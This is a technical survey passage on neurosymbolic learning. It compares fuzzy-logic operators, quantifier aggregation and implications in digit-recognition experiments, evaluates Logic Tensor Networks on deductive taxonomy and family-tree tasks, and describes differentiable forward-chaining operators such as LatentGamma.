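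Even a balanced implication can give a strange result. If training starts from 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" and adjusts both values directly along the Reichenbach slopes, it stops at about 0.33 and 1. The object is then rated as certainly black but probably not a raven, even though the value for "black" rose only because of a rule about ravens.

### The digit experiments

To compare operators in practice, van Krieken and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They kept the labels of 1% of the training images and hid the other labels. The network had to recognise digits and judge whether two images show the same digit. The rules connected the two tasks: two zeros are the same digit, an image that is the same digit as a zero is a zero, the same holds for each digit up to nine, and "same" is symmetric. Training on the labels alone gave 95.2% accuracy on test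 images, with a spread of 0.2 points.

Each of the first runs used one logic throughout, with "not a or c" as the implication. Product logic reached 96.5%, Gödel 95.3% and Łukasiewicz 94.9%. Only product logic clearly improved on training with the labels alone. Another experiment varied only the implication operator. The hidden labels also made it possible to check how often the gradients pushed in the correct direction.

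| Implication | Accuracy | Share of the push that raises conclusions | Correct when raising a conclusion | Correct when lowering a condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 96.3% | 9% | 73% | 98% |
| Łukasiewicz | 96.0% | 50% | 7% | 93% |
| Kleene-Dienes | 95.7% | 8% | 82% | 98% |
| Goguen | 93.6% | 99% | 0% | 87% |
| Gödel | 90.5% | 100% | 5% | – |

With Gödel and Goguen, adding correct rules made the network worse than having no rules. The most informative comparison is between Gödel and Łukasiewicz, because their slopes for the conclusion are identical and only Łukasiewicz also lowers the condition, which accounts for 5.5 points. The 98% in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because two random images are rarely both zeros, so lowering conditions blindly would also be right almost every time.

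The ranking among the best three is not settled. A companion study, *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020), used a different "and" and found Łukasiewicz slightly ahead of Reichenbach, at 97.0% against 96.9%. Gödel and Goguen again fell below the baseline. The same study trained one network with only the rules of the form "two zeros are the same digit". These rules mention digits only in their conditions, so they can never supply a positive example of a zero. Accuracy still rose from 95.0% to 95.6%. Because 95% of the gradient went into lowering the truth values of the conditions, the network had gained from learning what images were not.

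Reichenbach has a further weakness. At a = 0 and c = 0 the rule is already true, yet the slope against the condition is 1, and most objects lie near that corner. Van Krieken and colleagues therefore proposed sigmoidal implications, which pass the value I of an existing implication through an S-shaped curve:

((1 + e^(s/2)) × σ(s × (I − ½)) − 1) / (e^(s/2) − 1), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The constants keep 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, and s sets the steepness. With s = 9, the curve multiplies the original slope by 0.1 where the rule is fully true and by 2.3 where its value is 0.5, which shifts training towards the undecided cases. In the larger study, the curve made no difference with the Adam optimiser (96.3% either way), but with plain gradient descent the sigmoidal version of Reichenbach reached 97.3%, the best result for any implication. Adding rules about pairs of digits that sum to 9 raised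 the result to 98.0%. Ladder Networks, a method without logical rules, had already reached 98.9% with 100 labelled images, so the experiments are better evidence about operators than about the value of rules for reading digits.

### "For all" and "there exists"

A rule such as "ravens are black" applies to every object, but a program can evaluate it only on a finite sample. The program computes a truth value for each sampled object and combines these values into one number. That number depends on which objects are sampled, and van Krieken and colleagues point out that the computation is therefore no longer sound.

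The combining function matters even more. Suppose the sample has 1,000 objects. In one case, the rule has value 1 for 999 of them and 0 for one counterexample. In the other, it has value 0.99 for all 1,000.

| How to combine the values | One counterexample | All at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 1 minus root-mean-square shortfall | 0.968 | 0.99 |
| The same with power 20 instead of 2 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
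| Minimum | 0 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0 | 0.00004 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 |

When a universal statement is scored by averaging its truth values over all instances, a statement with a counterexample can score higher than one that is nearly true in every instance, even though classical logic counts the first as false. A rule with a satisfaction score of 0.999 can therefore still be false.

Taking the minimum over the sample gives "for all" its classical value but trains badly, because only the object with the lowest value receives a gradient, and that object may be a real exception, such as a raven covered in red paint. The Łukasiewicz version has a nonzero gradient only if the objects' shortfalls from 1 add up to less than 1, which for 1,000 objects means an average value above 0.999. The product shrinks towards 0 as the sample grows, but its logarithm is a sum with a useful gradient of 1/x for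 an object with value x. An object at 0.01 therefore gets about a hundred times the gradient of one at 0.99. The logarithm lies outside the range from 0 to 1, so this works only if "for all" is at the front of the formula.

In the digit experiments the log-product reached 96.3% and the root-mean-square version 96.2%. The minimum fell to 86.6% and Łukasiewicz to 78.2%.

Existential statements have the opposite problem. If exactly one of 1,000 objects satisfies a condition, "there exists one" is true, but the average is 0.001. If every object has value 0.01, the average is ten times higher, although no object plausibly satisfies the condition. Product logic gives too high a value in this second case, because its "or" over 1,000 values of 0.01 is 0.99996. The maximum gets both cases right, but it trains only the object with the highest value. Van Krieken and colleagues had the best results with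 a generalised mean, which raises the values to a power p, averages them and takes the p-th root. At p = 1 this is the plain average, so "for all" and "there exists" become the same function. On the rule that every digit has a partner with which it sums to 9, the generalised mean gave 96.9% with p = 1.5, against 95.3% for the maximum.

Operators also interact, so ones that work well individually may not work well together. With the generalised mean, the log-product and the sigmoidal implication, product "and" and "or" gave only 20.3% accuracy, while the Łukasiewicz versions gave 97.0%. Yet a system that used product logic throughout had scored 96.1% on the same task.

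Proof theory favours the minimum and maximum. Among several known fuzzy logics, *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports, only Gödel logic has a sound and complete first-order extension, with limits of the minimum and maximum as quantifiers. (The first-order theorem of Badia, Fagin and Noguera concerns a different kind of sentence.)

### Adding noise to Gödel logic

Gödel logic trains poorly, but it has the rounding property described earlier. With minimum, maximum and 1 − a, rounding the inputs gives the same answer as rounding the result. Daniele and van Krieken (2026), in *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search*, show how gradient descent changes the rounded values. They use positive numbers for true, negative ones for false and a change of sign for "not".

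Each step changes one variable. If the formula is a conjunction of "or" clauses and is false, that variable belongs to a false clause, and repeated steps eventually flip it. Once the formula is true, no step makes it false. Some classical programs for satisfiability problems (finding true-or-false values that make a formula true) also search by flipping one variable in a false clause at a time.

Such a search can get stuck. The formula "(A or B) and not B" is true only if A is true and B is false. If A starts at −0.3 and B at −0.1, the clause "A or B" is false. Its value is the larger of A and B, so training raises B. As soon as B is positive, "not B" is false and training lowers B again. B keeps crossing zero, and A never changes.

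The Gödel trick adds fresh random noise to every variable at each step. If the noise lifts A above B while both are negative, the step raises A, and the search can reach the solution. The share of noisy samples that make the formula true also estimates the total probability of all assignments that satisfy it. However, according to the paper's 2025 preprint, the training gradient does not estimate the gradient of that probability, so the method remains a local search.

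### Learning a formula and reading it out

In *Logic of Hypotheses*, Bizzaro and Daniele use the Gödel trick to learn the formula itself. They add a choice operator to propositional logic. For example, [a, b] ∧ ¬e stands for two candidate formulas, "a and not e" and "b and not e", and training selects one.

Each option in a choice has a trainable score. Suppose the scores, after noise, are 1.2, 0.4 and −1. The program subtracts the mean of the two largest, 0.8, which leaves 0.4, −0.4 and −1.8. An S-shaped function converts these into the weights 0.60, 0.40 and 0.14. Exactly one weight is always above 0.5. The choice becomes the formula "(weight 1 and option 1) or (weight 2 and option 2) or …", computed with minimum and maximum. Rounding the weights selects one option per choice and yields an ordinary Boolean formula. This formula gives the same yes-or-no result as the network on every input,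 provided no value is exactly 0.5. Product logic lacks the rounding property, so the two results can differ.

The test on images of tic-tac-toe boards shows how much performance can be lost when a trained network is converted to symbolic form. Each board consisted of nine handwritten digits that stood for X, O and blank, and the networks were trained only on whether X had won. One of the methods tested was a differentiable logic network, which learns a Boolean gate for each neuron. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.96 to 0.37 when Bizzaro and Daniele evaluated the extracted symbolic version. That is slightly below the 0.39 from always guessing the more frequent answer. The best form of Logic of Hypotheses rose from 0.97 to 0.99. Rounding never changes this method's decisions, so the rise probably occurred because the symbolic evaluation removes errors in reading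 the images. In 4 of 30 runs, the method found a fully correct formula for winning.

The guarantee comes with some loss of accuracy. On twelve tabular data sets, Logic of Hypotheses averaged 0.85, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary neural network. A rule learner based on product logic averaged 0.87 before its rules were extracted and 0.84 after. On the two data sets with the most classes, Logic of Hypotheses scored below even the extracted rules, with 0.69 against 0.74 on chess positions and 0.77 against 0.80 on recognising letters.

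Still, a Boolean formula justifies some loss of accuracy when the goal is deduction, because a symbolic reasoner can take it as a premise, derive its consequences exactly and check whether it contradicts the rest of the knowledge base. The test accuracy measured for the network also applies to the formula, so engineers do not have to validate an approximation separately. The formula may still be incorrect, and it can give wrong answers when the network that supplies its inputs misreads images. Logic of Hypotheses also lacks quantifiers. Bizzaro and Daniele suggest expanding them into conjunctions and disjunctions over all objects, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

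### Choosing operators

Newer comparisons mostly confirm the problem with flat slopes. On the task of learning digits from their sums, *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) found that Gödel logic without noise did worst of the t-norms it compared, at 82.9%. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) found that product logic generally did best among fuzzy logics, and that flat slopes do much less harm when the formula is only an added term in the loss, because the network's direct predictions still provide a training signal. Similarly, networks of logic gates remain hard to train because the signal weakens at every layer. In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) partly compensated for this by training them to imitate an ordinary network, which improved performance by up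 to 15% on some of 20 data sets.

*ANDRE* (2026) replaces the product with a smooth approximation of the minimum, because a product drops towards zero whenever one input is small.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) make a larger change in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, which deals with specifications that a network must provably meet. They score each statement with a real number, where lower is truer and 0 is the boundary between true and false. Their "and" of two statements with scores a and b is (1/p) × log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)), a smooth maximum. With p = 5 and scores of 0.2 and 0, the slopes are 0.73 and 0.27, so training mostly lowers the worse score but still acts on the other.

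They trained networks to classify MNIST digits correctly under every small change to the image, then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove this for each test image. It succeeded for 46% of images with the new logic (standard deviation 23 points across runs), for 10% with DL2 and for none with STL or any of four fuzzy logics. An automated search for violations had given far too favourable results for the fuzzy logics. With Gödel logic, it found no violation in 95% of cases, although the verifier proved none of them safe. The search follows the slope of the logical loss, which vanishes in fuzzy logics once a constraint holds, so the choice of logic can spoil the testing as well as the training.

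The smooth "and" explains only part of the better results. On a simpler property without connectives, STL and the new logic both reached 93% and DL2 only 24%, which suggests that the range of numbers is also a cause. Results were poor on a rule about dice, which requires the network to report exactly one of each pair of opposite faces. The new logic reached 15%, training without any logic 6%, and the fuzzy logics between 3% and 6%. Flinkow and colleagues describe their experiments as purely demonstrative, and Affeldt and colleagues consider it unclear which differentiable logic suits this kind of training best.

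For someone choosing operators now, the evidence supports these starting points:

| Purpose | Starting point | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from unlabelled data through rules in the loss | Product logic with the Reichenbach implication; log-product for "for all"; generalised mean with p between 1 and 2 for "there exists" | Whether the network satisfies rules by denying their conditions |
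| Extracting a Boolean formula | Minimum and maximum with noise | Runs that get stuck; lower accuracy with many classes |
| Meeting a specification that a verifier will check | Quantitative Linear Logic | Large variation between runs; evidence only from small networks |
| Checking a universal rule after training | Minimum over all available objects, with the worst cases listed | Genuine exceptions and objects outside the sample |

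## Logic Tensor Networks: fitting a first-order theory

Training through formulas can also start from a knowledge base alone, without images or labels. In *Logic Tensor Networks*, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016) built a system that does this, LTN, together with a fuzzy first-order language called Real Logic. Researchers have since applied LTN to image interpretation, recommendation and medical decision support (Rinaldi and Serafini, *sLTN*, 2026). In such tasks the axioms mainly have to improve predictions. Deduction is stricter, because the trained network should accept every consequence of the knowledge base and nothing else.

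### From axioms to a trained network

LTN replaces the interpretations of classical logic with groundings, which map each constant to a vector and each predicate to a function with values between 0 and 1. The procedure for the family of Ann, Bob and Cleo is as follows.

1. Each person gets a vector of, say, ten random numbers.
2. Each predicate gets a small network. In the 2016 version, the network for "ancestor" joins the vectors of two people into one vector v and outputs σ(uᵀ tanh(vᵀWv + Vv + B)). Training adjusts u, W, V and B, and the S-shaped function σ keeps the output between 0 and 1.
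3. The program evaluates every instance of every axiom. With three people, parent(x, y) → ancestor(x, y) has nine instances. If parent(Ann, Bob) currently has value 0.9 and ancestor(Ann, Bob) has 0.4, the Reichenbach implication gives 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46.
4. The program combines the instances into one value for the axiom. If the instance for Bob and Cleo has value 0.91 and the other seven have value 1, the axiom gets 0.93 from a plain average and 0.82 from the root-mean-square version of "for all".
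5. The values of all axioms together give the satisfaction score. Gradient steps then change both the vectors and the predicate networks so that the score rises. Facts such as parent(Ann, Bob) count as axioms without variables.
6. After training, a user can query any formula. For ancestor(Ann, Cleo), the program feeds the two vectors into the "ancestor" network and usually counts an output above 0.5 as true.

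In a longer paper also titled *Logic Tensor Networks*, Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) let quantifiers range only over listed objects. "Every mammal has a heart as a part" can then be true only if the hearts are on the list, whereas in EL one can reason about hearts that have no names. The 2016 version rewrote "there is a y" as a function of x, which outputs a new vector that can stand for an unnamed object.

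LTN also gives answers when the knowledge base contradicts itself. In one example, the axioms state that smoking causes cancer, but the facts include two smokers without cancer. In classical logic, every statement follows from such a knowledge base. The trained network instead compromised between the axioms and the facts. It predicted cancer for the smokers in a second group, whose cancer status was not given, slightly altered the facts about the two exceptions, and partly violated a rule that smoking spreads among friends.

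The method departs from deduction in step 6, because a query returns what is true in the one grounding that training found, whereas entailment requires truth in every logical model of the theory.

### The taxonomy test

In *On the Capabilities of Logic Tensor Networks for Deductive Reasoning*, Bianchi and Hitzler (2019) tested how much this difference matters. They gave LTN the direct links of a small taxonomy, such as sub(Cat, Feline), and three axioms stating that "subclass of" is transitive, that no class is a subclass of itself, and that no two classes are subclasses of each other. The network then had to judge, for every ordered pair of classes, whether the first was a subclass of the second. The paper reports 25 classes, but its figure names 24 and its results cover 24 × 24 = 576 pairs.

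| | Network accepts | Network rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Pair is in the transitive closure | 55 | 26 |
| Pair is not in the closure | 36 | 459 |

The F1 score was 0.64 over all pairs and 0.51 without the stated links. The published precision and recall imply that the network reproduced all 23 stated links but derived only 32 of the other 58. Its accuracy was 89%, only slightly better than the 86% it would have scored by rejecting every pair.

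These figures come from the best run. Bianchi and Hitzler tried three ways of computing "for all", two vector sizes and two network sizes, and generally selected the run with the highest F1 score. Choosing a run by F1 requires the correct answers, which a user without a symbolic reasoner would not have. The satisfaction score offers some guidance, since it was 0.99 for the selected run and 0.56 for one of the worst, whose F1 of 0.27 was barely above the 0.22 of random guessing.

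One frequent error was the inference that Cat is a subclass of Bird. Bianchi and Hitzler suggest that the knowledge base lacks the information to exclude it. We can confirm this by adding sub(Cat, Bird) to the correct closure and placing Cat, along with every class below it, below Bird and every class above Bird. The relation is still transitive, no class is below itself, and no two classes are below each other. All the axioms and stated links are exactly true, so this is a model of the knowledge base in which every cat is a bird.

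The axioms leave most pairs open in this way, settling only 186 of the 576. The 81 pairs in the closure are true, while their 81 reversals and the 24 pairs of a class with itself are false. Each of the other 390 is true in some logical models and false in others. In the extreme case, all 24 classes form a single chain, in an order that respects the stated links. This chain makes 276 pairs true, 195 of which do not follow from the knowledge base. It satisfies every axiom, but its F1 score is only 0.45.

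Better optimisation would therefore help mainly with the missing conclusions. Every logical model contains the whole closure, so a network that satisfied every instance of every axiom would miss none of the 81 pairs. It could still accept Cat as a subclass of Bird, along with up to 194 other unsupported pairs. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez got results that fit this pattern when they later repeated the task with the product connectives in *Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Under Open-World and Closed-World Assumptions*. Their network accepted every pair in the closure, but more than half of the pairs it accepted were wrong, and the F1 score was again 0.64.

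A network can score highly even when conclusions are missing. With 24 classes, transitivity has 13,824 instances, and Bianchi and Hitzler's best run computed "for all" as their plain average. The average can therefore be 0.99 when 138 instances are completely false.

Adding an axiom that Cat and Bird have no common members, and a rule linking this to "subclass of", would exclude the error. But it would also make the knowledge base entail "Cat is not a subclass of Bird", which it did not before. A symbolic reasoner avoids the error without the extra axiom.

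### Ancestors and redundant axioms

The second task used 17 people and 22 parent facts, with no facts about ancestors. Two of the six axioms were the ancestor rules from the family example. The other four stated that nobody is their own parent or ancestor, and that neither relation holds in both directions. The knowledge base entails 46 ancestor pairs, 24 of which need more than one parent link.

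Bianchi and Hitzler then added two axioms: that "ancestor" is transitive, and that a parent's parent is an ancestor. Some of the counts below are derived from the published precision and recall.

| | Six axioms | Eight axioms |
|---|---|---|
| F1, all ancestor pairs | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1, without direct parent links | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| False positives | 25 | 10 |
| Entailed pairs missed, out of 46 | 2 | 5 |

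The grandparent axiom is redundant for a symbolic prover. The two ancestor rules already imply that every parent's parent is an ancestor, so adding the axiom doesn't rule out any logical models or change any answers.

Transitivity is redundant only in a weaker sense. The six axioms allow a circle of three childless people, each an ancestor of the next, and transitivity rules this out. But the closure is already transitive, so the same 46 ancestor facts follow with or without the axiom.

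Even a fully redundant axiom changes the gradient during training. Suppose both parent facts start with value 0.9 and ancestor(Ann, Bob) is at 0.5 early in training. With the product connectives, the original rule pushes ancestor(Ann, Cleo) upwards with slope 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The grandparent axiom adds a slope of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because it does not depend on ancestor(Ann, Bob). If both rules have equal weight, the combined push is almost three times as strong as the original rule's alone.

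In *Towards Bridging the Neuro-Symbolic Gap*, Ebrahimi, Eberhart and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the network encounters each example more often when there are more axioms. This does not fully fit the results. Both new axioms have positive conclusions, so stronger training on them should mainly have reduced the number of missed pairs. Instead, that number rose from 2 to 5, and the improvement came from fewer false positives. Transitivity may have contributed by excluding some unintended logical models. The improvement could also be due to chance, since the table compares only one selected run from each setting.

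Wagner and d'Avila Garcez also found that redundant formulas do not always help. After training on four formulas, their network gave high truth values to four others, including those Bianchi and Hitzler had added. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez concluded that adding these formulas to the training would have brought no improvement.

Bianchi and Hitzler see querying new general statements as a main advantage of LTN. For example, their trained networks gave a value close to 1 to "if a is an ancestor of b, then b is not a parent of a". This follows from the six axioms, since otherwise a would be its own ancestor. But a high value is weak evidence of deduction, because a rule counts as true for every pair that fails its condition. The six-axiom network accepted 69 ancestor pairs, including 22 parent pairs. If its parent predictions were correct, the false statement "every ancestor is a parent" would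 fail for only 47 of 289 pairs and still average about 0.84.

### Comparison with plain networks, and the cost of training

To see what the axioms contribute, Bianchi and Hitzler also trained an ordinary network on 100 parent and 100 ancestor statements, some true and some false. LTN received the same examples plus the six axioms. On 189 unseen ancestor statements, LTN reached an accuracy of about 0.89. The ordinary network reached 0.84, the same accuracy as labelling every statement false.

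The paper reports a precision of 0.12 and a recall of 1 for the ordinary network. These figures cannot be right, because they would require about 250 positive answers to 189 questions, so the two labels are probably swapped. Swapping them does not change the F1 score, which is 0.21 for the ordinary network and 0.61 for LTN. The axioms clearly helped, but the comparison does not test deduction alone, because both networks were trained on examples of ancestors.

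Information from outside the knowledge base can help even more. Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced LTN's random starting vectors with fixed vectors computed from text, which are similar for names that occur in similar contexts. They trained on 1,400 facts about organisms and tested on 7,077 others. The F1 score rose from 0.12 to 0.84 for "mammal" and from 0.40 to 0.81 for "animal". A program that applied only the 22 rules in the knowledge base would have derived 45% of the test facts, with no errors. Many of the network's additional correct answers therefore came from similarity between the names' vectors rather than entailment.

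With these vectors, LTN can also classify organisms absent from training. On these organisms it scored 0.88 for "animal" and 0.80 for "fungus", while an ordinary network with the same vectors but no axioms scored 0.87 and 0.64. This is useful for completing a database, but it is not transfer to new names in the logical sense, because the text-based vectors depend on the names themselves.

Training time depends mostly on how many variables an axiom contains. Bianchi and Hitzler timed 5,000 training epochs on an ordinary processor, with 30 constants and 30 predicates. Training took 14 seconds when predicates had one argument (30 instances per axiom), 150 seconds when they had two (900 instances) and 6,500 seconds when they had three (27,000 instances). Transitivity needs three variables even though "subclass of" has only two arguments, so an ontology with 100,000 classes would give it 10¹⁵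 instances. Training on a sample of these would leave most of the possible inferences unchecked.

### Searching for a counterexample

Badreddine and colleagues define a formula as a logical consequence of an LTN knowledge base if its value is at least a threshold q in every grounding where the knowledge base's satisfaction score is also at least q. They choose q between 0.5 and 1 because trained networks rarely satisfy a knowledge base completely. No program can inspect every grounding, so they compare two approximations.

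One way to check whether a formula follows from a theory is to train several times and query the results. Badreddine and colleagues test this method by asking whether A follows from "A or B", which it does not, because A could be false and B true. If A and B have truth values a and b, the product connectives give "A or B" the value a + b − ab, whose slope is 1 − b with respect to a and 1 − a with respect to b. These slopes are equal when a = b, so training that starts with both values at 0 raises them together until both are 1. All ten runs ended there, which would lead a user to conclude wrongly that A follows.

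This failure depends on the starting point. If training followed the same slopes from a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, it would stop with B at 1 and A at about 0.19, which is a counterexample. Varying the starting point can therefore help, but it does not guarantee that the runs will find every relevant logical model of a larger knowledge base.

The other approximation is refutation, a search for a grounding that satisfies the knowledge base but not the formula. The program minimises the formula's truth value plus a penalty for failing to satisfy the knowledge base. In the example, the penalty is ten times the amount by which the satisfaction score falls short of the threshold q = 0.95, and it is almost flat above that threshold.

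A and B both start at 0 and rise at first because the penalty dominates. "A or B" reaches 0.95 when each is at about 0.78. The program can then lower A as long as B rises enough to compensate. The search ends with A at 0 and B at 1, which correctly shows that A does not follow.

A search that finds a counterexample is conclusive under the paper's definition, because anyone can recompute the two values. A failed search does not prove that the formula follows, since the optimiser may have missed a counterexample. In the same paper's experiments on adding handwritten digits, the optimiser got stuck near its starting point in about one run in five. Badreddine and colleagues say that after a failed search the consequence "is assumed to hold". Symbolic refutation proves the consequence by deriving a contradiction from the premises and the negated conclusion.

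The threshold also makes the definition differ from classical consequence. Suppose the knowledge base contains A and "if A then B", and q is 0.95. If A has value 1 and B has 0.93, the implication also has value 0.93. The root-mean-square method, which the paper uses to combine axioms, gives the knowledge base a satisfaction score of 0.9505. This is above the threshold but B's value is not, so B is not a consequence and modus ponens fails.

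A large knowledge base may not even entail its own axioms. If 399 axioms have value 1 and one has value 0, the satisfaction score is 1 − √(1/400) = 0.95. The false axiom is then not a consequence of the knowledge base, although it would be if it were the only axiom. This violates the requirement that irrelevant premises must not remove conclusions. Taking the minimum over all axioms fixes this problem, but modus ponens can still lower the truth value slightly. If A and the implication both have value 0.95, B may be as low as 0.947.

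A designer can avoid false refutations by rounding the truth values in the grounding and checking the axioms with ordinary logic. If every axiom is then true and the formula is false, the search has found a classical counterexample. For the taxonomy, this takes fewer than 15,000 simple checks. The method could also expose the error about cats and birds, because the correct closure satisfies the axioms and makes sub(Cat, Bird) false. But each statement requires its own search, so checking just the 91 pairs that the taxonomy network accepted would take at least 91 training runs. Badreddine and colleagues left a comparison with Bianchi and Hitzler's approach for future work.

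### Open-world and closed-world tests

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez examined how the results depend on the treatment of statements that a reasoner cannot derive. The closed-world assumption treats these statements as false, while the open-world assumption leaves them unknown unless the reasoner can derive their negations. They compared LTN with Prolog, a logic programming language that makes the closed-world assumption, and with the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq), which does not.

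Adding negative facts, such as "Feline is not a subclass of Cat", improved the F1 score on the taxonomy from 0.64 to 0.97. The final network had a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.93. The negative facts came from assuming that the knowledge base was complete and treating pairs outside its transitive closure as false. They therefore supply most of the answer, since given all the pairs outside the closure, accepting every other pair would produce a perfect score. The experiment shows that the network can represent the closure almost correctly, but a symbolic computation had already found it.

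The ancestor task is a better test of deduction because the added information was general rules. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez introduced the rules in four stages and compared the answers with the complete family tree.

| Stage | Ancestor pairs that Coq could prove | Prolog F1 | LTN F1 | LTN precision | LTN recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 2 | 22 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 1 |
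| 3 | 22 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The largest improvement came in stage 3, from rules with negative conclusions about ancestors. These rules exclude many of the unintended logical models that positive rules allow.

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez conclude that LTN outperforms logic-based methods when information is incomplete. This is true if the aim is to reconstruct the family tree. In stage 3, however, LTN accepted about 50 pairs, and Coq could prove only 22 from the rules available at that stage. At least 28 of the pairs LTN accepted therefore did not follow from the rules, though most of them were true of the family. Prolog had a lower F1 score because it returned only pairs it could derive. In stage 4, when the rules were enough to derive all 46 pairs, Prolog found all of them without error, and LTN's F1 score was 0.88.

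That score is slightly better than the 0.85 that Bianchi and Hitzler reached with eight axioms. The mean error fell more clearly, from 0.14 to 0.04, and the new network used less than 1% as many adjustable parameters. The improvement does not extend to statements that the knowledge base leaves open. Even in stage 4, Coq could neither prove nor disprove 186 of the 289 possible ancestor statements, but LTN still assigned each of them a truth value.

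Training several networks could reveal some of these open statements. If two networks both satisfy every axiom after rounding but disagree about a statement, neither the statement nor its negation follows. For Horn rules, a designer could also add a small penalty for every fact the network rates as true. This would favour the smallest logical model, which contains exactly the entailed facts, without supplying the answers in advance. None of these experiments tried such a penalty. Rinaldi and Serafini's 2026 version can express rules about time steps and positions in a graph, but it still learns by maximising satisfaction, so when a rule set has many logical models, the optimiser determines which one the network learns.

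## Running rules inside a network: forward chaining and backward proof

Logic Tensor Networks use rules only to score a grounding. A network can instead apply the rules to derive conclusions. It can work forwards from the facts to everything that follows from them, or backwards from a question to the facts that would prove it.

### Rules as layers of weights

In 1994 Hölldobler and Kalinke built the immediate-consequence operator out of threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. One rule instance in the family example is ancestor(Ann, Bob) ∧ parent(Bob, Cleo) → ancestor(Ann, Cleo). Its hidden unit receives weight 1 from each condition and has threshold 1.5, so it switches on only if both conditions are true. The output unit for ancestor(Ann, Cleo) receives weight 1 from every rule with that conclusion and has threshold 0.5, so one satisfied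 rule is enough. Feeding the outputs back in as inputs runs the next round. According to *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, three layers of such units are enough for every propositional program, but two are not.

A later system, CILP, also gives each rule one hidden neuron, which can handle negated conditions as well as positive ones. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) describes the translation from rules to network. CILP uses differentiable activation functions, so engineers can write rules into the network and then train it on data. But d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, warn that this training is not guaranteed to preserve the rules.

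Fuzzy connectives offer another way to build the operator. *Neural Decision-Propagation for Answer Set Programming* (2026) combines a rule's conditions with a t-norm, combines rules that share a conclusion with the matching "or", and repeats until the values stop changing. When all values are 0 or 1, this gives the classical result. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* computes one round with two matrix products and caps the sums at 1, which is equivalent to using the Łukasiewicz connectives.

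In all these systems somebody supplies the rules, but differentiable inductive logic programming (∂ILP), by Evans and Grefenstette, learns them. The designer fixes a template that limits the predicates, the number of conditions and the number of rules, and gradient descent learns how much weight to give each candidate rule that fits it. ∂ILP cannot learn a program outside the template, as Mejri points out in *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026). Later work such as *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) represents the operator as a matrix and replaces its hard threshold with a smooth one.

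### LatentGamma

Mejri's own operator, LatentGamma, computes the closure of Horn rules without variables. Each atom (a possible fact, such as parent(Ann, Bob)) has a value s, which starts at 1 for stated facts and 0 for all others. Formulas set every weight, so the operator needs no training. One round has four steps, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

1. For a rule with k conditions, let m be the sum of their values. The rule's gate is a = σ(10 × (m − k + ½)), which is 0.993 if all conditions are fully true and at most 0.007 if one is false. (Strictly, m is a weighted sum over all atoms, with weight 0.99995 for the rule's conditions and 0.00005 for the others.)
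2. The rule sends 4.75 × a to its conclusion. That is 4.718 if all conditions are true and 0.032 if exactly one is missing.
3. Each atom adds up what it receives and subtracts a threshold θ, which gives φ. If R rules have the atom as their conclusion, θ = (4.718 + 0.032 × R) / 2. Atoms that no rule can derive have θ = 9.436.
4. The new value is s + (1 − s) × σ(φ) × σ(5φ).

An atom counts as true if its value is above 0.5. Mejri prints 4.687 where the formula gives 4.718, but the slip is harmless.

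The family rules contain variables, so we first write out every instance. Three people give 18 atoms and 36 rule instances. Each ancestor atom has four instances, so θ is 2.423 for all the ancestor atoms. In round 1, parent(Ann, Bob) satisfies the rule for ancestor(Ann, Bob). The ancestor atom receives 4.718 from that rule and another 0.032 from an instance with one of its two conditions satisfied. This gives φ = 4.750 − 2.423 = 2.327, so the new value is σ(2.327) × σ(11.6) ≈ 0.911.

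| Atom | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ancestor(Ann, Bob) | 0 | 0.911 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| ancestor(Bob, Cleo) | 0 | 0.911 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| ancestor(Ann, Cleo) | 0 | 0.0000007 | 0.907 | 0.992 |
| ancestor(Cleo, Cleo) | 0 | 0.0000007 | 0.0000013 | 0.000002 |

After two rounds, the atoms with values above 0.5 are exactly the five facts in the closure, with no unsupported ones such as Cleo being her own ancestor.

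Mejri's theorem states that the same formulas work for every propositional Horn program, though programs with many atoms or many rules per conclusion need larger weights. The tests used four programs with 33 to 504 atoms and 500 random sets of starting facts for each. LatentGamma agreed with a symbolic reasoner in all 2,000 cases and needed at most 32 rounds.

Mejri also writes that no earlier differentiable system represents the closure exactly for arbitrary Horn programs. This is doubtful because *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* (2022) cites a theorem that CILP's network computes the operator exactly.

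### The leak

The values in the last row of the table keep rising because a sigmoid gate is never exactly zero. Every round adds a little to every atom that is not yet fully true, and step 4 never lowers a value. If the network ran forever, all 18 atoms would reach 1, including parent(Cleo, Ann). The closure is therefore not a fixed point of LatentGamma, and the theorem guarantees correct answers only from a certain first round to a certain last round.

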